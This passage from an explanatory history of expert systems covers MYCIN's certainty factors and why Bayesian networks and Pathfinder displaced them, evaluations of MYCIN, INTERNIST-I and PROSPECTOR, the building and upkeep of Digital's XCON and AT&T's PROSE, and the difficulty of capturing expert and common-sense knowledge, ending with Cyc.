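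The ratios also show that a certainty factor is not a probability. Evidence with a certainty factor of 0.8 multiplies the odds of a disease by 5. This raises a probability of 20 per cent to about 56 per cent, but a probability of 1 per cent to less than 5 per cent.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if the pieces of evidence are conditionally independent, both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. The designers wanted rules that anyone could add without checking the others, and Heckerman proved that allowing this amounts to assuming independence.

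Suppose one rule gives *E. coli* a certainty factor of 0.6 if the laboratory report mentions Gram-negative rods, and another gives it 0.6 if the ward notes mention them. The program combines these to 0.84, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 6.25. But if a nurse copied the notes from the report, there is only one observation, and the ratio should be 2.5. If the probability of *E. coli* was 20 per cent beforehand, it should rise to 38 per cent, but the program's figures imply 61 per cent.

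A careful rule writer would catch that pair, but most overlaps are less obvious. For example, a high fever and a high white cell count both reflect the severity of an infection. MYCIN's builders wanted such overlaps because a patient's record often lacks some results, and another rule could then fill the gap. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of their 1984 book, acknowledges that when all the results were present, nothing in the program stopped it from using the same information several times. Rule writers had to compensate by putting related findings into one rule or lowering the certainty factors. Many small pieces of evidence caused trouble even without an obvious overlap, since ten rules with certainty factors of 0.2 each combine to 0.89.

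The condition about false hypotheses is harder still to meet. Suppose the organism must be A, B or C, and two tests are usually positive for B and negative for C. For each organism, the results may be independent. But if a doctor knows only that the organism is not A, a positive first test makes B more likely, and so makes a positive second test more likely. The results are therefore dependent given "not A", which the scheme forbids. MYCIN's list had 120 organisms, so ruling one out left many more possibilities than in this example. In a later survey, *The Certainty-Factor Model*, Heckerman concludes that certainty factors make stronger assumptions than simple Bayes, the method they were meant to improve on.

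### Why MYCIN worked anyway

Despite these flaws, MYCIN did well in a blinded evaluation of its treatment advice. Adams thought the flaws did little harm because MYCIN's chains of reasoning were short and its hypotheses simple, but he doubted the scheme would do as well in many other fields.

The team's own evidence came from 1979, when William Clancey and Greg Cooper tested ten meningitis cases with every certainty factor in the rules rounded to a coarser scale. With five intervals, for example, the only positive values left were 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.

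| Intervals between 0 and 1 | Same organisms and drugs | Different organisms, same drugs | Different organisms and drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 |

Even when its certainty factors could only be 0.5 or 1, MYCIN prescribed the same drugs in seven cases out of ten. Buchanan and Shortliffe explain that most conclusions depended on a single rule, so the program seldom had to combine certainty factors, and that one antibiotic covers many organisms. The experiment supports their claim that experts didn't need to choose carefully between 0.7 and 0.8. It is weaker evidence for the method of combination, which was the same in every run, and ten cases is a small sample. It also suggests that errors in the scheme mattered less in infectious disease than they might in other subjects.

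Some of the team had doubts well before this. In 1976 Victor Yu, who was writing the meningitis rules, gave many of them values such as 0.05 and 0.1, so that it took several rules together to pass the 0.2 threshold. Clancey objected that nobody could weigh such fragments without their context, and that adjusting the values until the system behaved correctly would defeat the purpose of separate rules.

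The MYCIN team defended certainty factors mainly on practical grounds. Experts would give one number per rule, but a sounder method needed at least two, and the program already performed well. The numbers also reflected more than likelihood. MYCIN's rules gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas* in burned patients because the infection is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. The builders eventually described certainty factors as heuristics for combining uncertainty with the importance of acting, and wrote that their attempt at a theoretical justification "was flawed". That is a fair defence of MYCIN, but people building another system can't use it to tell in advance whether the numbers will work.

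### Bayesian networks

Bayesian networks, also called belief networks, displaced certainty factors in research. They keep probability and state the dependencies between variables explicitly. Each network is a graph with a node for each uncertain variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. The arrows never form a cycle. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. Several people had invented versions of the idea, the earliest in 1921. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, did the most to bring it into AI, especially with his 1988 book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*.

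Heckerman illustrates it with a story about Sherlock Holmes. Dr Watson, a practical joker, telephones to say that Holmes's burglar alarm is ringing. Mrs Gibbons, a more reliable neighbour, reports the same. Holmes then remembers that earthquakes can set off the alarm, and turns on the radio for news of one. The network has six variables: earthquake *e*, burglary *b*, alarm *a*, newscast *n*, and the two calls *w* and *g*. Arrows run from *e* and *b* to *a*, from *e* to *n*, and from *a* to each call. The probability of any complete combination is then a product of the entries in the tables:

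P(*e*, *b*, *a*, *n*, *w*, *g*) = P(*e*) P(*b*) P(*a*|*e*, *b*) P(*n*|*e*) P(*w*|*a*) P(*g*|*a*)

The missing arrows reduce the number of probabilities the network needs. Leaving out an arrow from burglary to Watson, for example, encodes the assumption that a burglary affects Watson's call only through the alarm. Six yes-or-no variables with arbitrary dependencies would need 63 probabilities, but this network needs 12. To find the probability of a burglary given both calls, a program adds up the products for all combinations that include a burglary and both calls, then divides by the total for all combinations that include both calls.

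A rule-based version would include the rules "if alarm, then burglary" (0.99) and "if earthquake, then alarm" (0.95). The table compares the two approaches using Heckerman's numbers, with the certainty factors converted into likelihood ratios.

| What Holmes has heard | Rules multiply the odds on a burglary by | Network multiplies them by | Probability in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| both calls | 17 | 16 | 0.16% |
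| both calls and news of an earthquake | 80 | 6 | 0.06% |
| only news of an earthquake | 17 | 1 | 0.01% |

When the calls are the only evidence, the rules do nearly as well as the network. If Holmes then hears of an earthquake, he should suspect a burglary less, because the earthquake explains the alarm. The rules instead raise the odds of a burglary, because the earthquake makes the alarm more likely and the alarm rule applies whatever the reason for believing that the alarm went off. Even if nobody has called, the rules treat news of an earthquake as strong evidence of a burglary.

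Adding a rule that an earthquake counts against a burglary doesn't fix this, because without any calls, news of an earthquake should make no difference. A correct set of rules would need one for each combination of calls and news. In the network, the effect of the news on the probability of a burglary follows from the tables, so nobody has to write a rule for it.

Networks also let experts estimate probabilities from cause to effect. Doctors generally find it easier to judge how often a disease produces a symptom than how strongly the symptom indicates the disease, which depends on how common all the other possible causes are. Networks are somewhat less modular than rules, since anyone who adds a new cause of the alarm must revise the alarm's table. They can also be slow to compute, because exact calculation in an arbitrary network is NP-hard.

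### Pathfinder

MYCIN's designers believed that nobody could collect enough probabilities for a large medical subject. Pathfinder, begun in 1983 at Stanford and the University of Southern California, tested that belief. It helped pathologists identify diseases from sections of lymph nodes under a microscope, and covered more than 60 diseases and 130 features. General pathologists found the subject hard, and in one large study experts changed as many as 65 per cent of the general pathologists' diagnoses of certain lymphomas.

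Heckerman and colleagues first looked for alternatives to simple Bayes because they expected it to perform badly. Heckerman's *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* describes a trial inside Pathfinder of simple Bayes, a method with the independence assumptions behind certainty factors, and a method related to the Dempster–Shafer theory, another alternative to probability. Such experiments, together with the theoretical analysis, led the team to return to probability. Daphne Koller, a Stanford computer scientist, notes in lecture slides that simple Bayes outperformed the first version of Pathfinder, which was rule-based.

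The team then built a Bayesian network, because some features clearly depended on others. To make this manageable, Heckerman had the expert, the pathologist Bharat Nathwani, draw small networks for groups of easily confused diseases, which a program merged into a large one. Nathwani estimated 13,736 of the large network's 74,854 probabilities, and the program calculated the rest. The whole job took about 85 hours, compared with 48 for the simple version.

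*An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* (Heckerman and Nathwani, 1991) compared the two probabilistic versions on 53 cases that other pathologists had referred to Nathwani. A community pathologist entered what she saw on the slides. Nathwani rated each version's output from 0 to 10 without knowing which version had produced it, and the network scored about one point higher on average. Its top diagnosis matched the reference diagnosis in 50 cases, compared with 47 for the simple version.

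Three cases are a small difference, but misdiagnosing lymph node disease can be fatal. Nathwani valued avoiding a one-in-a-million risk of death at 20 dollars, which made the better diagnoses worth about 6,000 dollars per patient. The extra 40 hours of work would pay for themselves after three patients. There was still an 8 per cent chance of a gap this large arising by luck.

Nathwani also made the reference diagnoses, from the same list of features, so the figures measure agreement with the expert who supplied the knowledge. Heckerman and Nathwani did not use the true disease as the reference because, in an earlier study, the non-specialist's errors in reading slides had hidden any difference between the versions. The network's arrows do not account for all of its advantage. Nathwani had learned more since building the simple version, and in five of the twelve cases where the network did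 clearly better, the dependencies helped only indirectly, because he could estimate a feature's probability more accurately when told the value of a related one.

The comparison therefore shows that modelling dependencies was practical and probably useful. The evidence against certainty factors comes mainly from the mathematics and the earlier trials. Shortliffe seems to have accepted this evidence, since he and Heckerman describe Bayesian networks in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* as overcoming many of the older method's limitations. Commercial rule-based systems kept using certainty factors for some time because the method was simple and came built into the software.

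Bayesian networks had another advantage, which mattered more as medical records moved onto computers. Every number in a network is a probability, so a program can revise an expert's estimate by counting cases. It can't do that with a certainty factor that mixes how likely an infection is with how dangerous it would be to miss.

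## How well did expert systems perform in tests and in daily use?

MYCIN's rules were rules of thumb, so nobody could prove its advice correct, and the team could only compare it with what specialists would have done. In two early tests, infectious-disease specialists reviewed MYCIN's conclusions on 15 patients with bacteria in the blood, and each time they approved of about 75 per cent. *The Problem of Evaluation* reports that the team found this discouraging because it wanted 90 per cent before using the program clinically. But nobody knew how often specialists would approve of one another's advice. The reviewers also knew they were judging a computer, and one complained that it had no adequate sense of how sick the patient was.

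### MYCIN's blinded test

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes a third test, which dealt with both problems. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases from a county hospital's past meningitis patients, including tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial infections. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford then prescribed drugs from the same written summaries. The eight were five faculty specialists, a research fellow in infectious diseases, a resident (a doctor in training) and a medical student. They could use textbooks and take as long as they liked. The hospital's actual treatment provided a tenth set of prescriptions.

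Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, judged the results. For each case, they first wrote down their own choice of drugs, then rated the ten prescriptions as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable. The prescriptions arrived in random order and in a standard format, and the specialists did not know who had written each one or that one of the prescribers was a computer.

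| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases in which most judges accepted the treatment, out of 10 | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
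| Faculty member 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty member 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The five faculty members averaged 55.5 per cent. MYCIN also prescribed sparingly. The hospital's doctors had covered every treatable organism too, but they gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases. In six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough.

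The result supports the claim that MYCIN chose drugs about as well as Stanford's specialists, but the study was too small to rank the best prescribers. MYCIN led the top faculty member by two ratings out of 80, and the judges' opinion of a single case could change eight. Yu and colleagues name the small number of cases as the study's main limitation, and say they couldn't add more because each judge was already rating a hundred prescriptions.

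The judges also agreed with one another surprisingly little. *The Problem of Evaluation*, a later analysis of the same data, found that any two of them gave the same verdict on a prescription only 59 per cent of the time. They accepted 53.5 per cent of all the prescriptions, so two judges accepting prescriptions at random at that rate would have agreed about half the time. Disagreement on this scale pushes everyone's score towards the middle and hides real differences. The same analysis also scored the judges as prescribers, wherever their own choices matched a prescription on the list, and four of the eight scored higher than MYCIN. The study therefore places the program among the specialists, but below some of the leading authorities on meningitis.

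The test measured only the choice of drugs, from summaries that people had already prepared. It did not show whether doctors would use the program, what the program would cost, or whether patients would do better.

### Why MYCIN never reached the wards

The team had meant to try MYCIN on hospital wards, but it retired the knowledge base on infectious diseases in 1978, before the results of the blinded test appeared. One reason was that, after three years of support from the National Institutes of Health, the project could find funding only for its AI research. Medical agencies wanted a finished product, and some seemed to think that anyone could make one by copying sentences from textbooks into rules. By 1977 the project's medical collaborators were also moving on.

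MYCIN was also inconvenient to use. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, a consultation usually meant typing answers to 50 or 60 questions, and the number grew as the team added rules. Some of the answers were already stored on other computers in the same building. Few doctors wanted to type, and most would rather have telephoned a specialist. MYCIN ran only on a kind of computer that hospitals did not own, and it covered just meningitis and blood infections, too narrow a range to justify the expense. Doctors at a teaching hospital had specialists on site and needed little help. The likely users were doctors elsewhere, whom the team did not meet every day.

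The builders wrote that they had naively believed in the "better mousetrap" theory, that a good program for an important problem would come into use on its own. Their experience shows that accurate advice was not enough to get a program used. It doesn't show how doctors would have responded to MYCIN on a ward, because nobody tried it there.

### INTERNIST-I and PROSPECTOR

INTERNIST-I, developed at the University of Pittsburgh, covered some 500 diseases across internal medicine. In 1982 Randolph Miller, Harry Pople and Jack Myers reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that they had tested it on 19 difficult cases, which the journal had published as exercises in diagnosis. Of the 43 confirmed diagnoses in these cases, the program made 25, the treating doctors made 28, and the experts who discussed the cases for the journal made 35.

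This was a stricter test than MYCIN's, because it compared the program's answers with confirmed diagnoses rather than with judges' opinions. Confirmed diagnoses would have been a poor standard for MYCIN, which had to recommend treatment before the laboratory had identified the organism, when a sensible prescription can miss a rare cause that no specialist would have expected. Miller, Pople and Myers concluded that INTERNIST-I was not reliable enough for clinical use. It could not reason about anatomy or the order of events, it sometimes attributed a symptom to the wrong disease, and it could not explain its conclusions. Still, coming within three diagnoses of the hospital's own doctors on such hard cases was impressive for a program that covered so many diseases.

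PROSPECTOR, from SRI International, advised geologists on where to look for ore. Using data from a mining company that had already been exploring and drilling at Mount Tolman in Washington State, it marked an undrilled part of the site as promising, and later drilling found molybdenum ore there. This was a real prediction that could have failed, but one success is little evidence of how often the program would be wrong. People often credit PROSPECTOR with discovering the deposit, sometimes valuing it at $100 million, but the program was extending a known prospect, and such large sums are for ore that nobody has ever mined.

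Even so, PROSPECTOR and MYCIN were the main examples that *The Problem of Evaluation* could give in 1984 of expert systems whose decisions had undergone a structured test. It identified essentially none whose builders had formally assessed how acceptable the system was to its intended users. Evidence about daily use comes mostly from industry, above all from XCON.

### Configuring a computer

Digital Equipment Corporation let customers choose the parts of their computers from a long list, so most of the machines it sold were one of a kind. For each order, a technical editor checked that the parts would work together and drew diagrams showing the assembly technicians where everything went. Digital had tried several times to automate this work with conventional programs and failed. In December 1978 the company began talking to John McDermott of Carnegie-Mellon University, who offered to write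 a small rule-based prototype for one model, the VAX-11/780.

A typical order contained about 90 components, out of some 420 that Digital supported for this model. In *R1*, McDermott (1980) estimates that a configurer needed about eight facts about each supported component, or more than 3,300 in all, as well as the constraints on how components could go together. One constraint involves backplanes, the panels that circuit boards plug into. A box holds five small backplanes, and one large backplane can usually replace two small ones. It can't replace the second and third, because all the boards in a backplane must draw power from the same regulator, and the box has one regulator for the first two positions and another for the rest.

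XCON kept the facts about components in a database and the constraints in rules. One of its rules for power supplies amounts to this:

- If the program is currently assigning power supplies,
- and one of the modules on the computer's main internal connection is already in a cabinet,
- and the module's position there is known,
- and the cabinet has room for a power supply for that position,
- and the order includes a power supply that is still unused,
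- then install the power supply in that space.

Another rule covers a kind of module that also needs its own voltage regulator. This rule has all the conditions above and two more, and it installs the regulator along with the power supply. When several rules match, XCON uses the most specific one, so it uses this rule instead of the general one. A further rule adds a regulator to the order if the customer has left it out.

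### Why XCON hardly needed to search

McDermott expected the program to generate and test, as DENDRAL had at first. Some rules would propose a way to extend the configuration, and others would check the proposal and send the program back if it was wrong. The checking rules proved unnecessary. The program usually had enough information at each step to choose an action it would never have to undo, so it built a single configuration from beginning to end.

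McDermott's *The Formative Years* puts a typical XCON order at about 1,000 steps, with an average of three possible ways to continue at each. A program that chose blindly and backtracked from its mistakes could run almost indefinitely, but XCON took about two and a half minutes of computer time.

McDermott identified two conditions that a task must meet. The program must be able to tell from the current situation whether an action is acceptable, and there must be an order of work in which each decision affects only what is still undecided. Human configurers, particularly novices, sometimes made decisions in the wrong order and had to go back.

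XCON needed search for one subtask, which was a packing problem, because no known method solves such problems without it. Certain boards had to go into boxes in an order as close as possible to an ideal sequence, within limits on space and power. XCON tried the ideal sequence first, then looser ones, and added another box if those failed. In a sample of 20 orders, it succeeded on the first attempt in 18 and needed three attempts in the other two.

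XCON is strong evidence that specialist knowledge can replace search. It is stronger evidence than the DENDRAL figures because the reduction in search occurred in thousands of steps on ordinary commercial orders. This reduction was possible because the experts already knew a good sequence for the subtasks and the task allowed one. McDermott left open how many other subjects would meet both conditions.

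### From prototype to production

The prototype took about three person-months and had around 250 rules. When Digital saw it in April 1979, it could configure simple orders correctly. McDermott guessed it had about half the knowledge it needed. By the end of September it had about 750 rules, because experts who looked at its mistakes kept mentioning exceptions they had not thought of before.

In October and November six experts checked XCON's work on the 50 most recent orders, in batches of ten. They spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about an hour on each of the rest. They found 12 mistakes, ten of them in details finer than human configurers worked out. After each batch, McDermott and an engineer at Digital corrected the errors, and XCON reran the faulty orders with the next batch, so the program improved during the test. The experts thought that XCON would probably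 do the job better than people, whose attention lapses.

Digital put XCON into regular use in January 1980. A technical editor supervised it and checked its diagrams before they went to the technicians. By April it had configured more than 300 further orders, and experts had judged all but nine acceptable. But from May to December, factory staff sent in problem reports on about 40 per cent of orders. The reports fell into five roughly equal groups: wrong component descriptions, wrong rules, missing rules, data entry errors, and mistaken complaints. If each report concerned a different order, faults in XCON's own rules and descriptions affected about a quarter of orders. Digital had hoped for at least 90 per cent correct.

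McDermott's figures on rule use may explain why the 50-order test had looked so much better. Over a sample of 20 orders, about a third of XCON's rules fired in every order and another third in none. Even a careful test on a few dozen orders therefore used the common rules repeatedly and left much of the knowledge about exceptions untested. Orders were also becoming more complicated, and by the end of 1980 all of Digital's assembly plants in the United States were using the program.

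Some complaints were about how a system fitted working practice rather than its accuracy. McDermott had designed XCON to add any parts missing from an order, but in July 1980 a factory manager told him that this made the program less useful. About a fifth of orders were incomplete, and the factory assembled what it could while asking the customer about the rest. XCON's diagrams showed a complete machine, so the technicians could not build from them. The fix was to have XCON configure such orders twice, once with the missing parts and once without the components that depended on them, which took about 50 more rules.

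### What did XCON save?

Two estimates of XCON's value are in circulation, $25 million and $40 million a year. *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* (1989), a retrospective by Digital specialists Virginia Barker and Dennis O'Connor, gives the higher one, a net return of more than $40 million a year. That figure covers a family of configuration programs, of which XCON was the first. O'Connor was not neutral, since he had been the project's main sponsor inside Digital from 1979.

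The $25 million figure appears mostly in general histories, which usually date it to the mid-1980s and don't say who calculated it or how. It may be compatible with the lower figure if that one counts XCON alone or an earlier year. McDermott's papers report errors, staff and computing time but no sums of money, so they don't settle the matter. XCON was probably worth a good deal to Digital, which kept it in service and expanded it for years. Outsiders can't check either figure, and neither shows how much of the benefit a conventional program might have provided by then.

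### A program that was never finished

Expert systems also cost money after delivery. McDermott worried that Digital's managers thought of XCON as an ordinary program that would one day be free of errors. He had tried to persuade them that it was more like a human expert, who always has more to learn.

The rules grew untidy as he added them one by one. In 1980 four people at Carnegie-Mellon rewrote the program in OPS5, a newer version of the rule language, and cut it from about 750 rules to about 500. They eliminated about 150 of those rules by removing duplicates, finding more general rules and simplifying the way the program worked. By December the program had grown to about 850 rules because Digital had asked for new abilities, such as planning where the cabinets would stand in the customer's room.

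Digital hired 12 people to look after the system, five of whom maintained the program itself. Polit, a member of the company's AI staff, says in *R1 And Beyond* that it took them about a year and much help from Carnegie-Mellon to take over, since most were engineers with no background in AI. He thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. Digital later set up a 14-week course, followed by a nine-month apprenticeship, to train people for the work.

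XCON had 2,500 rules when Polit wrote. By 1987 it had 6,200, and about half of them changed every year, or roughly 60 a week, according to Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*. Most of these changes were unavoidable, because Digital kept releasing new computers and components, and XCON couldn't process orders for a new product until its rules covered it. Soloway and colleagues considered XCON's performance satisfactory, but the program was becoming more and more difficult to change.

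### How a new rule can disturb old ones

A new rule in a knowledge base can change when the old ones fire, even though people can in principle add rules independently. Suppose a small configuration program has two rules and, rather like XCON, prefers the one with more conditions when both match.

- Rule 1: if a board has no place yet and a slot is free, put the board in the slot.
- Rule 2: if a board has no place yet, a slot is free, and the board controls a printer, put the board in the slot and add a printer cable to the order.

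Rule 2 always takes priority over Rule 1 for printer boards, so every customer who orders one gets a cable. Then the company introduces some boards that run hot, and an engineer adds a third rule.

- Rule 3: if a board has no place yet, a slot is free, the board runs hot, and the slot is next to the fan, put the board in the slot.

Each rule is sensible by itself. A year later the company sells its first printer board that runs hot, and a customer orders one.

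| Knowledge base | Rules that match | Rule that fires | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 2 | the board is in a slot, and the order includes a cable |
| Rules 1, 2 and 3 | 1, 2 and 3 | 3 | the board is next to the fan, and the cable is missing |

Once Rule 3 has fired, the board has a place, and Rule 2 no longer matches. Nobody has altered Rule 2, and Rule 3 doesn't mention printers, so an engineer who reads either one will see nothing wrong. Adding a fourth rule for hot printer boards would fix this order, but if boards can have any mix of five such properties, there are 32 combinations to consider. A better repair is to take the cable out of Rule 2 and write a separate rule that adds a cable to any printer board without one, but the engineer has to understand how the rules work together to see that.

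McDermott had limited the problem by dividing the job into subtasks and making each rule apply in only one of them. In 1980 each subtask had about eight rules, and he found that harmful side effects were rare and usually stayed within the subtask. Eight rules form only 28 pairs that might interfere with each other, but a subtask that grew to 80 rules would have 3,160.

*The Problem of Evaluation* describes the same difficulty in medical systems, where new knowledge could spoil a program's answers on cases it had handled well. It recommends keeping a library of old cases and rerunning them all after each change. This catches many errors, but it would miss the hot printer board, which had not come up in any old order.

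### What RIME changed

Digital responded with a new rule language called RIME ("R1's implicit made explicit") and began to write XCON's successor in it. In the old program, a rule often fired at the right moment only because its writer had chosen conditions that gave it priority over other rules. The intended order was not written down, so maintainers had to reconstruct it. RIME required writers to state which kind of subtask a rule belonged to and its role there, such as proposing an action, ruling one out, choosing between several, or carrying one out.

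In the printer example, choosing a slot and completing the order would then be separate steps, so the fan rule could determine the slot without keeping the cable out of the order. The language also grouped rules into modules, so each maintainer could specialise in part of the product range, which had become too complex for any one person to know.

There is little evidence on how much this helped. Soloway and colleagues, including Bachant, who had worked on RIME, assessed the new version's potential to be easier to maintain, not what it cost to maintain over several years. Digital kept rules but gave up the idea that a large collection of them could do without an explicit plan.

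### Descriptions in place of rules: AT&T's PROSE

AT&T's network equipment division went further with PROSE, a configurer for telephone equipment that processed its first order in August 1990. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993), in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, describe XCON as expensive to maintain and present PROSE partly as a response to that problem. While most of XCON's rules specified what to do next, PROSE's knowledge base, written in a language called C-Classic, described what a valid product is, and other parts of the program determined how to use that description.

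For example, one type of shelf has seven slots, which two kinds of circuit board share. A statement in the knowledge base limits the number of boards of one kind to seven minus the number of the other. If a customer wants two of one kind, the program works out that at most five of the other will fit. It uses the same statement to reject an order for two of one kind and six of the other that a customer has drawn up without help. Sales staff, engineers and order clerks each had their own interface to the program, but all of them used the same set of descriptions.

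C-Classic also checked the descriptions against one another. If an engineer added one that contradicted the rest, the system usually reported it when loading the knowledge base, before processing any customer's order. OPS5 had no such check, because two rules can interfere with each other without contradicting each other. To keep the checking fast, the designers of C-Classic left out some forms of expression, including "not" and a true "or". Wright and colleagues say that this caused no major problems, although they had to add some hand-written tests.

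Separating the description from the procedure meant using search again. The first product PROSE configured was a switching system with up to nine cabinets. PROSE looked for solutions with one cabinet, then two, and so on, and offered the user every solution that used the fewest cabinets. This was practical because the product had perhaps 100,000 possible configurations, a small number for a computer.

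The strongest evidence for the design is how the developers handled a major revision of that product soon after the first release. They changed only the knowledge base, and the change took effect for all three groups of users at once. Declarative descriptions made each change easier to make and check, but somebody still had to find out what had changed and write it down. Some of AT&T's products changed almost as fast as Digital's, for which Wright and colleagues quote 40 to 50 per cent a year, and the developers had no say in when the changes came.

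The comparison with XCON is also loose. PROSE was a moderate-sized system, and its developers could learn from ten years of Digital's experience. Their paper gives only expected financial benefits, with no measurements, and reports no maintenance costs to compare with XCON's. The knowledge base made up only 15 per cent of the code for the first product, and the rest was conventional software, but changing the knowledge base still required someone who knew C-Classic. The developers hoped to build tools that would let product experts, most of whom were not programmers, update it themselves.

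## Why was expert and everyday knowledge so hard to write down?

In most expert-system projects, a knowledge engineer interviewed the expert, turned the answers into rules, ran the program on some cases and returned to the expert with its mistakes. Feigenbaum and others called this step the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. Peter Jackson's textbook *Introduction to Expert Systems* estimates that interviews usually yield two to five rules a day, so a system the size of MYCIN would need 100 to 250 days of interviews. PUFF's builders started with a finished inference engine and still averaged only about one rule for every two days of their own work.

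### Why experts could not dictate their rules

Writing down expert knowledge was slow partly because the engineer had to learn the subject's vocabulary, good experts were busy, and experts often disagreed, as the judges in MYCIN's evaluation did. A harder problem was that people who do a job well often can't describe how they do it. XCON's experts, for example, thought of many exceptions only when they saw the program's mistakes.

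Psychologists also had reasons to distrust the descriptions people did give. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the rightmost pair about four times as often as the leftmost. When asked why, they talked about the quality of the stockings, and nobody mentioned position. A knowledge engineer who interviewed these shoppers would have written plausible rules about fabric that did not describe how they chose.

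Simon and the psychologist K. Anders Ericsson argued in 1980 that people report their thinking fairly reliably while solving a problem, but often guess when they explain afterwards why they did something. Knowledge engineers therefore recorded experts thinking aloud over real cases, as Newell and Simon had done in their psychological work. But a step that has become automatic through long practice no longer passes through the expert's attention, so the expert cannot report it. A radiologist may simply see a shadow as a tumour, and that may be the skill the engineers want to capture.

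### Tools for getting knowledge out of people

TEIRESIAS, a program that Randall Davis wrote at Stanford in the mid-1970s, let a doctor correct MYCIN's rules directly. When MYCIN reached a wrong conclusion, the doctor followed its explanations back to the faulty or missing rule and typed a new one in English. TEIRESIAS then compared the new rule with existing rules on the same subject. For example, most rules that mentioned the site of a culture and the type of infection also mentioned where the organism had entered the body. If the new rule left out the point of entry, the program offered to add it. The comparison needed a good stock of existing rules, so it helped more with later rules than with early ones.

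Another technique, the repertory grid, came from the psychologist George Kelly. Suppose the expert is a mechanic who has listed the common reasons why a car won't start. The program picks three, say a flat battery, a broken starter motor and an empty fuel tank, and asks how two of them are alike and different from the third. The mechanic might answer that the engine turns over with an empty tank but not with the other two faults. The program asks the mechanic to rate the remaining faults on this trait, repeats the process with other sets of three, and derives rules from the resulting table of ratings. The mechanic only has to compare cases, which is easier than stating rules. But the method suits problems where the answer comes from a fixed list, as MYCIN's did, and it collects only traits that the expert can name.

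Sandra Marcus and John McDermott wrote SALT, a tool for tasks that involve building something, which helped produce a program for designing lifts. It prompted the expert for how to work out each value in the design, what limits the values must respect, and what to change when a design breaks a limit. SALT turned the answers into rules, so the expert did not have to think about the order in which the rules would fire.

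Interest in such tools grew quickly. John Boose, who had built a repertory-grid program at Boeing, and Brian Gaines of the University of Calgary started the Knowledge Acquisition Workshops in 1986. *Knowledge Science and Technology* (Gaines, 2000) reports that they planned for about 40 specialists and received some 120 papers and more than 400 requests to attend. By 2000, 30 such meetings had been held in North America, Europe and Asia, with over 1,000 papers. Many participants came to think that rules could not simply be "extracted" because they did not already exist in the expert's head, and that the engineer and the expert had to build a model of the task together.

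Interviewing experts sometimes worked very well. Gaines cites an account by engineers at the drug company Eli Lilly, who wrote an expert system to judge whether fermentation tanks were behaving normally, as a specialist named Phil did. Within a few weeks Phil was satisfied that the program reached the same conclusions as he did from the same data. It saved him 40 hours a month, and it paged him or an assistant when it found a problem or its result was uncertain. This is the company's own account of one success, but it fits the general pattern that interviews worked best where the expert judged a limited set of measurements and somebody could check the program's conclusions case by case. Other researchers tried to avoid interviews by having programs learn rules from examples.

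### Brittleness

Even a complete set of an expert's rules covers only the expert's subject. McCarthy pointed out in 1983 that if a doctor told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of the disease long before the two weeks ended. MYCIN had no rules for replacing lost fluids and did not represent the fact that a patient can die during treatment. McCarthy acknowledged that a doctor would know to look elsewhere for the rest of the treatment, so the program was safe only when used by someone who already had the missing knowledge. He added that expert systems "usually do not recognize their own limitations". Abrupt failure on cases slightly outside the ones the rules were written for is called brittleness.

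In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) describe an expert who enters the rule that if a doctor asks a patient "Do you have *x*?" and the answer is yes, then the patient has *x*. The rule works for most symptoms but fails for anything a patient might lie about. People notice the problem because they know what doctors, patients and interviews are, but the program has only a function that returns yes, no or unknown.

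A programmer can add the exception "unless the patient might lie about *x*" and list the embarrassing conditions, but will forget a few, and the list will need to change as attitudes change.

### The Cyc project

Douglas Lenat left a professorship at Stanford in 1984 to work on this problem at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. His project, Cyc (from "encyclopedia"), aimed to build a knowledge base of what everybody knows, which expert systems could use when their own rules didn't cover a case. He also expected it to ease the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck, since people could enter a new fact by copying and editing a similar one.

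This is how Cyc was meant to repair the rule about the doctor's question.

1. Cyc asks the expert what the operation "asked in interview" is, and the expert points to the existing entry for querying.
2. Cyc looks up the steps involved in querying: one person communicates a question, and the other remembers the answer and communicates it back.
3. Cyc looks up what each step requires. The listener must understand the message, the speaker must want to convey it, and the memory must be accurate.
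4. Cyc negates each requirement to get an exception. The rule may fail if the patient misunderstood the question, misremembered the answer or didn't want to tell the truth, or if the doctor misunderstood the reply.

Nobody had to foresee these exceptions, but they don't show whether this particular patient is lying. Lenat and colleagues noted that a longer search would produce more and more exceptions, each less likely than the last. The program would also need a rule for when to stop searching.

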